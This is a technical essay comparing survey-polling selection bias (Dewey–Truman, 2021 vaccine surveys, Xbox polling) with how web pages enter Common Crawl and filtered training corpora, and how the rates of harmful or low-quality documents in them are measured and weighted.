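American pollsters continued to use quotas. In 1948 the three best-known polling organizations, run by George Gallup, Archibald Crossley and Elmo Roper, all forecast that Thomas Dewey would beat President Harry Truman. Gallup's last forecast put Dewey five points ahead, and Truman won by more than four. The interviewers had met their quotas for characteristics such as sex, age and economic level, but within each quota they could choose whom to approach.

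A Social Science Research Council committee reported in 1949 that the miss had several causes. The pollsters had stopped interviewing too early to catch a late swing, and had misjudged what undecided voters would do. Their samples also included too many better-educated people, who leaned towards Dewey. Only this last cause is a failure of quotas, so quotas don't explain the whole miss. But Gallup's quota polls had also overstated the Republican vote in 1936, 1940 and 1944. Those errors caused little concern because Roosevelt won by enough each time that the polls still predicted the right winner.

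Meng used the correlation of 0.005 between being in the sample and having the property to show how little a huge sample can be worth. He estimated it for the 2016 election from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey that recruited mostly from opt-in panels and invited a sample matched to the US adult population. The sample contained too few people who said they would vote for Donald Trump.

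Meng's best-known figure, that 2.3 million responses were worth about 400 random ones, comes from a thought experiment, not from this survey. He pooled all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign, guessed that they had reached 1% of eligible voters, and assumed that they shared a bias of about the size he had found. In a tied race, that bias would mean that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The pooled polls would then show Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.06 points, while a random sample of 400 has a margin of about 5 points. The figure of 400 depends heavily on the assumed bias, since the pool would be worth 40,000 random responses if the gap in response were ten times smaller.

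Meng used the raw responses and left the survey's weights for a later study. His result therefore shows that matching the invitations did not make the answers representative, but not how much of the error weighting would have corrected.

### Vaccination in 2021

The COVID-19 vaccines allowed a better test of weighting because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

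| Survey | Responses | Variables used in weighting | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state, and unnamed attributes of Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Education, race and ethnicity, age, sex, state, household size | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Gender, age, race, education, region, metropolitan status, income, and party in some waves | 4.2 points |

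The CDC's count was also imperfect. If it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error could have been between 14 and 20 points, and the Household Pulse survey's between 11 and 17. Either error would still be far larger than the survey's margin of error. In April, the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

The Facebook survey did not weight on education or race. After weighting, only 21% of its respondents had no schooling beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults, and 68% were white, compared with 60%. People with less education were less often vaccinated, so the education gap pushed the survey's estimate up. Based on the vaccination rates that the Household Pulse found at each level of education in late March, correcting the education shares would lower the estimate by about 3 points. The same calculation for race gives a reduction of about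 half a point. The survey's estimate was about 11 points too high at the time, so matching these shares as well would have left most of the error.

The Household Pulse still overestimated vaccination after weighting its sample to match the population. Only 14% of its raw sample had no more than a high school education, and weighting raised this to the correct 39%. It also weighted on race, age, sex and state, partly in combination, but its vaccination estimate in May was still 14 points too high. Among people of the same age, sex, education and state, those who answered must have reported being vaccinated at a higher rate than the rest had been. Some of them may have answered incorrectly, since the comparison can't separate false answers from selection.

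Bradley and colleagues suggest that party and rural residence might account for part of the difference. Both were related to vaccination, and neither of the large surveys weighted on them. The Census Bureau can't ask about party, and there is no undisputed figure for the party shares of American adults.

The small Axios–Ipsos survey did better mainly because of how it found people. Ipsos recruits its panel by mail from a random sample of postal addresses, and gives a tablet and internet access to those who have none. The Household Pulse could invite only the roughly 81% of households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or an email address, and the Facebook survey could invite only active Facebook users. To test this, Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave from March on age and gender alone, roughly as Facebook did. The error grew by one point, to 2 points, while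 Facebook's estimate for the same period was 11 points too high, so most of the gap remained even with nearly the same weighting variables.

A small sample does not by itself protect a survey from error. Bradley and colleagues examined three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure.

### The choice of weighting variables

A single outcome might be unusually hard to estimate, so it helps to look at many. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018), a Pew Research Center study, used more than 30,000 interviews collected in the summer of 2016 from three opt-in panel companies. Each company had to fill the same demographic quotas. The questionnaire included 24 questions whose answers were known, at least approximately, from high-quality government surveys.

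With quotas but no weights, the average error was 8.4 percentage points. Half of the questions had errors under 4 points, and the samples were within 2 points on family income, home ownership, marital status and health insurance. But they were off by 32 points on voting in the 2014 midterm election, 29 on volunteering, 23 on voting in 2012 and 20 on owning a tablet. People who sign up to answer surveys online are probably more likely than others to volunteer, vote and own a tablet, whatever their age or education.

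Mercer and colleagues then applied weights in several ways. The simplest was raking, which adjusts the sample to the correct shares for one variable at a time and repeats the cycle until all the variables match. They also tried more elaborate methods based on machine learning. They compared weighting on demographics alone (age, sex, education, race and region) with weighting on demographics plus party, ideology, voter registration and whether someone was an evangelical Christian.

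Demographic weights lowered the average error from 8.4 to about 7.6 points. Adding the political variables lowered it to 6.3 with raking, and to 6.0 with the best method and a large sample, a total reduction of about 30%. No elaborate method beat raking by more than 0.3 points. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 reduced the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error with raking stayed at 6.3 points.

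The new variables helped most on questions they were related to. For political engagement, such as voting, demographic weights reduced the average error of 22.3 points by 2.9 points, while the full set of variables reduced it to 10.6, partly because the set included voter registration, which is very close to voting. On personal finances, the political variables made the estimates slightly worse, so no single set of weighting variables works for every question.

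To weight by party, Mercer and colleagues needed the share of Americans who belonged to each party. No government survey measures this, so they took the shares from other surveys, including Pew's own large study of religion, and used a statistical model to combine them with census data. The opt-in samples improved because surveys with better samples had already measured the right variables.

### A forecast from Xbox players

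Wei Wang, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and Andrew Gelman polled users of the Xbox games console during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign, collecting about 750,000 interviews from some 345,000 people. The sample was 93% male, and 65% were under thirty, compared with 19% of the electorate. The raw answers were useless as a forecast, but after adjustment the estimates were in line with those of leading analysts who had combined hundreds of conventional polls.

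The team adjusted the sample using multilevel regression and post-stratification. They divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which gives 176,256 combinations. Most combinations contained few or no players, so the team used a statistical model that estimated support for Barack Obama in each one partly from data on similar combinations. For older women in Ohio, for example, the model could draw on the answers of other women, other older people and other Ohioans. The team then weighted each estimate by that combination's share of the electorate, taken from the 2008 exit poll.

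The model made it possible to use so many variables at once, but the choice of variables matters more. Most people vote for the same party twice running, so among people with the same party and past vote, selection can distort the estimate only a little. In an invented example, half of all voters chose a party last time, 90% of them will do so again, and 5% of the other half will switch to it, so its true support is 47.5%. If its supporters are 20% more likely than everyone else to answer a poll, the raw estimate is 52.1%, an error of 4.6 points. Weighting on past vote reduces the estimate to 48.7%, an error of 1.2 points, even though supporters are still 20% more likely to answer within each half. Weighting on sex and age removes almost none of the error if the resulting groups are all evenly split.

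Elections are also favorable cases because past results provide good outside figures and one outcome matters far more than the rest. Mercer and colleagues did not test this kind of modelling because it needs a separate model for each question. They note that it may be the best choice for an election but inefficient for a survey on many topics. In a 2013 task force report quoted in *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples*, Baker and colleagues similarly wrote that nonprobability samples have often done well in election polls, but that the evidence is less clear in other fields and in surveys that measure many things.

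### From people to documents

The sizes of these errors don't carry over to documents. For example, we can't use a 14-point error in a vaccination survey to predict how far off an estimate of spam will be. Some of the causes, such as people refusing to respond or changing their minds in the last week of a campaign, don't apply to documents either.

The way matching fails in surveys does carry over to web data. Language and topic, much like age and sex in a poll, are easy to record and match but may be only weakly related to the property being estimated. The Household Pulse had the right shares for education, race, age, sex and state and was still wrong, so having the right shares for language and topic is not enough reason to trust estimates from a sample of web pages. The Pew study's worst errors came on questions such as volunteering, where the habit being measured was probably close to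 what made people join a panel. The link between selection and the measured property is even closer when a filter selects pages for quality and the sample is then used to estimate quality.

A corpus builder who wants to repeat the Xbox success needs the equivalent of a past vote, which might be the record of the site a page comes from or the score of an automatic classifier. Builders have one advantage over pollsters, because they can compute such a score for every document they hold and know its exact distribution. But they don't know its distribution among pages they never collected or have already deleted, like a pollster who doesn't know how many Republicans there are.

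Estimating a rare property takes more accuracy than forecasting an election. Vote shares are usually near 50%, and an error of one point is a good result for a pollster. If 1% of pages are harmful, an error of one point either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero. In the invented election, weighting helped because past vote split people into a group that nearly all supported the party and a group that hardly did. Weighting would help as much with harmful pages only if the strata put most of them into groups where nearly every page is harmful. Strata with harmful rates of 2% and 0.5% would leave nearly all of the bias.

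Estimates about documents also can't be checked against a public count. Gallup overstated the Republican vote in three elections before the error led it to predict the wrong winner, and people noticed then because the votes were counted. Nobody counts the harmful pages on the web, so a similarly large error in an estimate of them could go unnoticed for years.

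## Can weights repair the way web pages enter a crawl and a filtered corpus?

Common Crawl and many corpus builders publish their selection rules, so we know more about why a web page was included than a pollster usually knows about why a voter answered. For some of these rules, an analyst can calculate or approximate a page's probability of selection, π, and weight the page by 1/π. Weighting cannot help with rules that exclude pages outright, because those pages have a π of zero.

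### From a link to a training document

If a local history society publishes a web page about an old mill, the page has to pass several selection steps before a language model can train on it.

Common Crawl first has to discover a page's address. It keeps a database of addresses learned from links, from small crawls that look for new pages, and from sitemaps, in which sites list their own pages. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack), which draws on interviews with Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer, reports that the database held 25 billion addresses in August 2023. This database is the sampling frame for each crawl. If nobody links to the mill page and the society has no sitemap, the page isn't in the frame.

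Next, the site has to allow the crawler. A site's owner can publish a file called robots.txt that states which crawlers may fetch which pages. Crawlers can ignore this file, but Common Crawl follows it. Facebook has blocked Common Crawl for years, and the *New York Times* and other publishers now do the same to keep their articles out of AI training. The crawler also can't log in or pay, so it misses many scholarly journals altogether, as Thompson (2024) points out in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*.

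The page then has to fit into the month's quota. Since 2017 Common Crawl has allocated its quota mainly by harmonic centrality, which measures how close a domain is to all other domains along chains of links. The harmonic centrality of a domain x is

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

where the sum runs over all other domains y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain with no path to x adds nothing. If three domains link directly to the history society and ten more reach it in two steps, its score is 3 × 1 + 10 × ½ = 8.

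Common Crawl is more likely to include a domain with a higher score, and it fetches more of that domain's pages. Each page starts with its domain's score, and Common Crawl raises the page's score if its address is new or the crawler has not visited it for a while. The minimum score for inclusion depends on the crawl's quota, which was about three billion pages in 2023. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a quota ten times larger would bring in more junk from lower-ranked pages.

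A page can also change on its way into the archive. Common Crawl's servers are in the United States, and multilingual sites tend to send them the English version, so a bilingual mill page would probably count as English. Thompson notes that Common Crawl cut every file off at one megabyte, which made more than a quarter of its PDFs unreadable. The corpus builder then filters and deduplicates the archived pages.

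### What is a crawl a sample of?

Weighting requires a target population whose subgroup shares can be determined, and the open web doesn't have such shares. In *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, Behrendt (2022) put that question to Common Crawl's mailing list, and Henry Thompson replied that it has no answer. Servers create many pages on request, depending on the address, the visitor's cookies and the time of day. An online calendar with a "next month" link can generate new pages indefinitely. Allison (2025) asked again in *CC as % of the web?*, and Thompson put the coverage at "0%, to quite a few decimal places". Rich Skrenta of Common Crawl agreed and called the web "fractally infinite".

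The German share of the web therefore has no definite value until someone specifies which pages count. These could be the addresses in Common Crawl's database on a given day, the pages of one crawl, or the home pages of the million most visited sites. Each choice leads to different shares and weights.

Common Crawl's crawl engineer told Baack that the crawl is "reasonably representative", but the staff were unsure in what way, and the director said that even defining comprehensiveness is a task. What a crawl should contain also depends on its use. The director gave the example of a researcher who wants to know how common hate speech is in some country and needs the pages that a model builder would throw away.

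The pages of one crawl are much easier to sample. The crawl's index lists them all, so researchers can draw pages with known probabilities, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) notes. Common Crawl also randomly divides each archive into 100 segments, and many researchers instead save effort by processing just one. A recent segment holds about 35 million pages.

In the paper that accompanies the slides, Thompson tested how closely segments resemble their archive by comparing the ranking of each segment's 100 most common file types with the ranking in the whole archive. The rank correlations averaged about 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. He also tested whether segments that match the archive on one feature match it on others. Segments chosen for their match on language ranked on average at the 66th percentile for file type and page length. Segments chosen for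 their match on page length ranked at the 51st percentile for the other two features, about the same as a random choice. Matching on one feature can therefore help with others, but how much depends on the feature.

His counts also suggest that pages don't enter segments independently. One file type occurs 37,414 times in the 2019 archive, an average of about 374 per segment. If each page had been assigned to a segment at random, nearly all segments would have between 310 and 440, but three neighboring segments have 354, 0 and 2. Pages of the same kind, perhaps from the same site, seem to end up in the same segment, so a segment's 35 million pages contain less information than 35 million independently assigned pages would. Drawing individual pages from the index avoids this problem.

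Thompson's test covers only how well a segment represents its archive. In his slides, he describes that as a first step and says that simple significance tests can't prove that any finite sample represents the web.

### Pages with a low chance of inclusion

Common Crawl publishes nearly everything an analyst needs to calculate weights of 1/π for the addresses it knows about. Its host index gives the number of known addresses and fetched pages for each host (a single site name, such as forum.example.org).

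Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, used this index to study 5.65 million hosts in a crawl from early 2024. For each host, he compared the fraction of known pages that the crawler had fetched with the fraction of fetched pages that passed the GneissWeb quality filter. The rank correlation between the two was only −0.08, but the median pass rate was 20% on the least-crawled hosts and 4% on the hosts that the crawler had fetched almost completely.

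Suppose two hosts have 1,000 known pages each. The crawler fetches 900 pages from the first, of which 4% pass the filter, and 100 from the second, of which 20% pass. The pass rate among fetched pages is (36 + 20)/1,000 = 5.6%. Weighting each fetched page by the ratio of known to fetched pages on its host gives weights of 1.11 and 10, and raises the estimate to 12%. If both hosts were in English, matching language shares would leave the estimate at 5.6%.

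Ostendorff makes essentially this correction when he estimates that the crawl did not fetch 58 million high-quality pages on hosts it had visited. He assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones, and says that nobody has measured this directly. Across ten classifiers, differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in page scores. Weighting by host can therefore correct for much of the variation, but the rest is within hosts, where the crawler may also have favored some pages.

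His data also show why language is a poor substitute for the host. Across all languages, hosts with higher harmonic centrality got slightly lower scores from DCLM, a quality classifier trained on English (correlation −0.083). Among English hosts alone, they got slightly higher scores (+0.064). The sign changes because centrality varies with language and DCLM scores hosts in other languages far higher than English ones. Correcting the language shares would remove the difference between languages but leave a small bias in the other direction among English pages.

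#### The core and the shell

A second source of unequal chances appears when we compare one crawl with the next. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, treat each crawl as a draw from an urn of domains. Between draws, some domains disappear from the urn and new ones replace them. If all domains were alike, the fraction of one crawl's domains that reappear in a later crawl would shrink towards zero as the gap grew. In Common Crawl's archives from 2020 to 2025 it doesn't shrink that way, so Paris and colleagues divide the urn into a core that never disappears and that every crawl includes, and a shell that comes and goes. The fraction of domains that reappear after t crawls is then

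g(t) = κ + (1 − κ) c αᵗ

Here κ is the core's share of the urn, c is the fraction of the shell that one crawl catches, and α is the fraction of the shell that survives from one crawl to the next. The second term shrinks toward zero as t grows, which leaves κ. Paris and colleagues also fitted the model to the total number of different domains seen over a run of crawls. Both fits gave a κ of about 0.4.

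Any single crawl over-represents the core, because it catches all of the core and only part of the shell. The core's share of a crawl is

μ = κ / (κ + (1 − κ) c)

The two fits disagree about c, so we use c = 0.5 only as an illustration. Then μ = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3) ≈ 0.57, and the core makes up 57% of the crawl's domains instead of 40%. If 1% of core domains and 5% of shell domains were spam, the true spam rate would be 3.4%, but the rate in the crawl would be 2.7%. Counting each shell domain twice would bring the estimate back to 3.4%.

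Real shell domains are harder to weight. Paris and colleagues take the disagreement about c as a sign that the shell mixes domains that crawls catch often with domains they seldom catch. A single weight would then be too large for the often-caught domains and too small for the others. The urn also contains only the domains that Common Crawl's policies keep eligible, so even perfect weights would support claims only about those domains, not about the whole web.

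In the model, the first crawl already contains the whole core, so pooling it with later crawls, as the Olmo 3 team did, can add only shell domains. If the pooled collection counts each domain once, the number of domains in it that have since disappeared will therefore grow as crawls are added.

#### What the correction costs

Schäfer (2016), in *On Bias-free Crawling and Representative Web Corpora*, built a crawler whose bias he could correct. An ordinary crawler collects the links from each page and visits them in turn, which favors pages with many incoming links. Schäfer says this bias can't be corrected afterwards. His crawler instead took a random walk, following one randomly chosen link from each page. A random walk visits pages roughly in proportion to their PageRank, a measure of importance based on links, and the number of times it returns to a page gives an estimate of that page's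 PageRank. Keeping each page with a probability inversely related to its PageRank then evens out the pages' chances of entering the corpus.

Schäfer's crawler first took 1.09 million steps through German-language sites but reached only 1,227 hosts, because sites mostly link to themselves and to a few partners. When Schäfer restricted it to links to other hosts, it reached 204,053 hosts in 2.09 million steps, but a full correction by discarding pages would have kept only about 125,000 of them, or 6%. Weighting would keep all the pages, but the weights would be so unequal that the estimate would still vary a great deal. Schäfer also set the crawler to look like an ordinary visitor and ignore robots.txt, which Common Crawl won't do.

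### Sites that shut the crawler out

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, compared a random sample of one billion tokens from a 2025 crawl with the million most visited websites. The two had similar mixes of languages and content types, except that the crawl had less adult content and more German pages. Someone who checked only these shares might well conclude that the crawl was a good sample of popular sites.

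But some kinds of news outlet block crawlers far more often than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% disallowed OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low.

Suppose there are 1,000 news outlets with high factual reporting and 1,000 with low. After the blocks, 446 of the first group and 963 of the second remain open, so the total falls from 2,000 to 1,409 and the ratio shifts from 50:50 to about 32:68. A builder could restore the share of news by giving each remaining outlet a weight of 2,000/1,409 = 1.42, but the ratio would stay at 32:68 because both groups get the same weight. If 2% of articles from the first group and 20% from the second contained a false claim, and all outlets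 published equally often, the true rate would be 11% and the weighted estimate would be 14.3%.

Weighting the two groups separately, by 2.24 and 1.04, would bring the estimate back to 11% if the open outlets in each group resembled the blocked ones. They may not, because popular sites block GPTBot more often (25.2% of the top thousand, compared with 10.6% of the top million). The accurate outlets that remain open may therefore be mostly smaller ones, with different subjects and error rates.

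These figures are for OpenAI's crawler, but a corpus built from Common Crawl depends on whether sites admit Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) measured this for a similar set of outlets, rated by the same website. In May 2025, 48.31% of reputable news sites and 3.14% of misinformation sites blocked CCBot. If there were equal numbers of both to begin with, the ratio of reputable to misinformation sites still open to CCBot would be 35:65, close to the ratio for GPTBot. In September 2023, the blocking rates were 4.79% and 0.97%, which gives 49:51. Weights calculated for a 2023 crawl would therefore be badly wrong for a 2025 crawl, even if the share of news stayed the same.

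Robots.txt may exaggerate the difference, because some sites refuse crawlers in other ways. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages while posing as ClaudeBot, a crawler of the AI company Anthropic. Of the reputable sites, 24.8% refused the requests, as did 25.6% of the misinformation sites. When they posed as another Anthropic crawler, the shares were 18.0% and 10.2%. They did not run this test for CCBot.

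Crawler blocking affects news especially heavily. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited the sites behind three well-known corpora up to April 2024. Sites that fully blocked at least one of several AI developers' or archives' crawlers supplied 5–7% of the corpora's tokens, up from about 1% a year earlier. Among the largest sources, the figure for news was nearly 45%. The share closed to Common Crawl is smaller, because some of these sites block only other crawlers.

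Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that sources with high factual reporting supplied 0.46% of the tokens in the 2020 release of FineWeb, a filtered English corpus made from Common Crawl, and 0.26% in the 2025 release. They don't claim that sites blocking crawlers caused the fall. They found no decline in educational quality, and the share of FineWeb's tokens that a classifier rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. This may be partly because education sites block GPTBot less often than news sites do (9.0% compared with more than 14%). Blocking can therefore bias an estimate of factual accuracy while having little effect on an estimate of educational value, much as the preference for moderated forums biased the harm estimate but not the football estimate.

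Earlier crawls contain pages from sites that have since blocked Common Crawl. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, came from domains that had blocked it by August 2025. A corpus builder can give these older pages more weight, but they can represent an outlet's articles about events since the block only if the builder assumes that the outlet's articles have not changed in the relevant way.

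### Filters that select on the property itself

A crawler collects more pages from well-linked domains, which may or may not be related to harm. A harm filter, however, removes pages because they look harmful, so the covariance between inclusion and harm in the bias formula is negative by design, unless the filter works very badly. A random sample of the filtered corpus then mostly measures how much harm the filter missed.

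Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English documents each, from a 2024 crawl. They used software to find people's names in the text, looked up each person's gender and origin in a database, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
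|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for the C4 corpus | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

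The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed more mentions of women than of men, although the difference for Perspective is tiny. This is partly because they removed pornography. Among Western women, the occupation removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. The counts cover only people whom the software could match to Wikipedia, so they leave out most private individuals.

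In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, an early filtered version of Common Crawl. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Dodge's team found its filtering was associated with a loss of terms describing groups vulnerable to discrimination. C4's builders removed every page that contained a word on a public list of obscene terms, which also removed harmless pages by and about gay and transgender people. If a researcher later samples C4 to estimate how often pages about these groups are hostile, the estimate could be too high or too low, because the filter acted on both hostile and harmless pages.

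The filters also differ in what they flag as harmful. The profanity-check classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. An analyst who knows only that a builder "filtered for toxicity" therefore knows little about which pages are missing.

Quality filters can raise the share of harmful sentences. The filter that favored pages resembling those shared on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences, but 69.3% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged. If 1% of sentences were flagged before filtering, about 1.26% would be afterwards. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones. So anyone who assumes that quality filtering lowers the share of harmful sentences could get the direction of the bias wrong.

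Weighting a filtered corpus by language, topic or site can't undo the filtering, because the weights apply only to pages that passed. Suppose a builder deletes every page with a toxicity score above 0.8. An analyst who knows how scores were distributed in the crawl can correctly weight the pages with lower scores, but no pages above 0.8 remain to be weighted. The analyst could guess the rate of harmful pages above the cut-off from the trend just below it, but the overall estimate would depend on that guess.

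The builder can prevent this by keeping a small random sample of the rejected pages, outside the training data. If a filter deletes 10 million pages and the builder saves 10,000 of them at random, each saved page gets a weight of 1,000 in an estimate about the crawl. C4 offers more than a sample, since it is available in both filtered and unfiltered versions. But most builders publish neither the rejected pages nor the full range of scores, so Ostendorff had to extract and score millions of pages from the raw archive himself.

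Outsiders can do the same whenever the filter's rules are public, because the deleted pages are still in Common Crawl. But Common Crawl doesn't include pages its crawler never fetched. To estimate the rate of harmful content on sites that block the crawler, a researcher would need the owners' permission or would have to assume that those sites resemble the ones that still allow crawling.

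## How are rates of harmful and low-quality documents measured, and how far do they vary within a subgroup?

Researchers estimate how much of a corpus is harmful or low-quality by defining the property, drawing a sample, and having people or a classifier judge each document. Published rates for web text range from under 1% to over 80%. Some of that spread is real, and some comes from differences in definition and method.

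### Recent audits

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label three million English web pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They looked for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. They call a page "toxic" if it promotes harm, for example by encouraging starvation diets, and "topical" if it discusses harm neutrally, as a clinic's page about eating disorders does.

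| Corpus | Toxic | Topical | Both together, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 8.9% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 14.5% |

Despite its filters, FineWeb has almost as high a rate of toxic pages as Common Crawl. The rates for individual kinds of harm differ more than the totals. Toxic sexual content is more common in Common Crawl (2.2% of the pages, compared with 0.9% in FineWeb), while toxic self-harm content is more common in FineWeb (1.6%, compared with 0.9% in Common Crawl).

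*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar figure. The researchers ran a safety classifier over 20,000 randomly chosen files from the mixture used to train Olmo 3. The classifier grades documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and they counted grades 3 to 5 as harmful. After they removed repeats within each file, 4.7% of the documents were harmful by this standard.

Native or fluent speakers of 23 languages inspected between 50 and 1,000 random documents per language from *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a large multilingual corpus. They marked pornography, text in the wrong language, leftover menus and similar boilerplate, and "unnatural" text such as keyword lists or obvious machine translation. Pornography was below 2% in most languages. Unnatural text varied far more, with a 95% interval of 24–30% in Czech and 0–1% in Catalan. For the previous release, described in *An Expanded Massive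 Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), annotators saw only the text and not which crawl it came from, so any expectation that older crawls were worse couldn't affect their judgments.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report the highest rates in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, but they counted entries in a tokenizer's vocabulary instead of documents. For each of 11 Chinese corpora, they trained a tokenizer on a sample of the text, which turned frequently repeated strings into single tokens. A language model then used web search results to sort the tokens into normal and "polluted" ones, such as phrases from pornography or gambling sites. The polluted share of tokens with at least three Chinese characters ranged from 0.50% in the WuDao corpus to 83.38% in OSCAR.

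These percentages are not shares of documents. They probably overstate how common pollution is, because they count only the longer tokens, and spam repeats long set phrases while most ordinary Chinese words have one or two characters. The comparison between corpora is more useful, because Zhang and colleagues used the same method for all of them.

### Different rates in the same language

A corpus can have the right language shares according to its labels even when much of the text is unusable. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) took 100 random lines from each of 205 single-language or translation corpora in five public datasets. They and 51 volunteers checked whether each line was real text in the right language and, in the translation data, whether the translation was correct. In 87 of the corpora, fewer than half of the sampled lines passed, and in 15 of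 those none did.

In mC4, the corpus used to train mT5, much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi. A sample could match mC4's share of text labeled Shona and still contain little Shona, because both shares are calculated from the same faulty labels.

This problem is hard to see in an overall average. When every audited language counts equally, 72% of mC4's lines were correct, but weighting the languages by size raises the figure to 93%. English alone supplies 36% of mC4's sentences, and the text in the eight largest languages is nearly all correct. The volunteers concentrated on the smallest languages, so neither average is a good estimate for the whole dataset. A builder who checked only a random sample of mC4 would rarely see the languages with the worst text.

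Parts of newer corpora still have this problem. In *HPLT 3.0*, between 66% and 75% of the documents labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian.

A correct language label may still be a poor guide to quality. Zhang and colleagues found 167 times as much pollution in a Chinese sample of OSCAR as in a Chinese sample of WuDao. They also audited one Chinese snapshot of Common Crawl per year, and the polluted share was 35% in 2021, 63% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 80% in 2026. If a researcher had labelled the 2024 snapshot and reweighted the results to the language shares of the 2026 crawl, the estimate for Chinese would still have been 35%, less than half the 2026 rate.

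Topic predicts harm better than language does, but only roughly. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) ran classifiers over more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots and found the most toxic text among adult pages and online communities. Science, health and law had the largest shares of high-quality pages. Stratifying by topic would therefore remove some of the bias, but topic shares don't distinguish moderated from unmoderated forums within online communities.

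### Do bad pages cluster by site?

Spam rates vary between hosts within a single language. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, used a language model to search for defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which has 26.5 million documents from 351,844 hosts. A native speaker then labelled samples of what the model found, without knowing where each text came from. The largest defect was a machine-generated content farm of 1,408,437 documents, which make up 5.32% of the corpus but come from only 2,851 hosts (0.8%). Because its pages are long, the farm supplies 12.3% of the words.

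The speaker judged 14 of 19 farm pages to be defective, meaning junk or not Slovak, compared with 2 of 25 pages drawn at random from the corpus. The usual filters were little help, since 87% of the farm would still pass stricter limits on language scores and duplication, compared with 52% of everything else.

The farm's share also varies over time, from almost nothing before 2022 to 38.7% of one crawl from 2023. A sample of 1,000 documents from that crawl would contain about 387 farm pages, whereas 1,000 from the whole corpus would contain about 53. The pipeline labelled all the documents in both samples as Slovak, so weighting by language would not reduce this difference.

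Adult content also seems to cluster by site, and some corpus builders label it by site. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, marks pages using a list of 3.5 million adult domains. It leaves removal to the user, mainly because the list wrongly includes some harmless sites. There is less evidence that hate speech clusters by site, since it can appear in a few comments on an otherwise ordinary site.

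Clustering matters when a researcher takes many pages from a few sites instead of drawing each page at random from the whole corpus. A common approximation is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (b − 1) × r)

where n is the number of pages in the sample, b is the number taken from each site, and r measures how alike pages on one site are. If pages on the same site are no more alike than pages on different sites, r is 0. If all pages on a site get the same label, r is 1.

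Suppose a researcher wants to estimate what fraction of the Slovak corpus belongs to the content farm. She draws 100 hosts with probability proportional to their size and reads ten pages from each. On each host, either every page belongs to the farm or none does, so r is 1 and her 1,000 pages give only as much information as 100 pages drawn independently. The margin of error is about 4.4 points, instead of the 1.4 that 1,000 independent pages would give. If she had given every host the same chance of being drawn, she would have had a 44% chance of missing the farm.

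For quality scores, r is smaller but still large. Ostendorff found that differences between hosts account for 43% to 62% of the variation in page scores, which suggests an r of roughly 0.43 to 0.62. A sample of ten pages from each of 100 hosts would then estimate the average score about as precisely as 150 to 210 independent pages.

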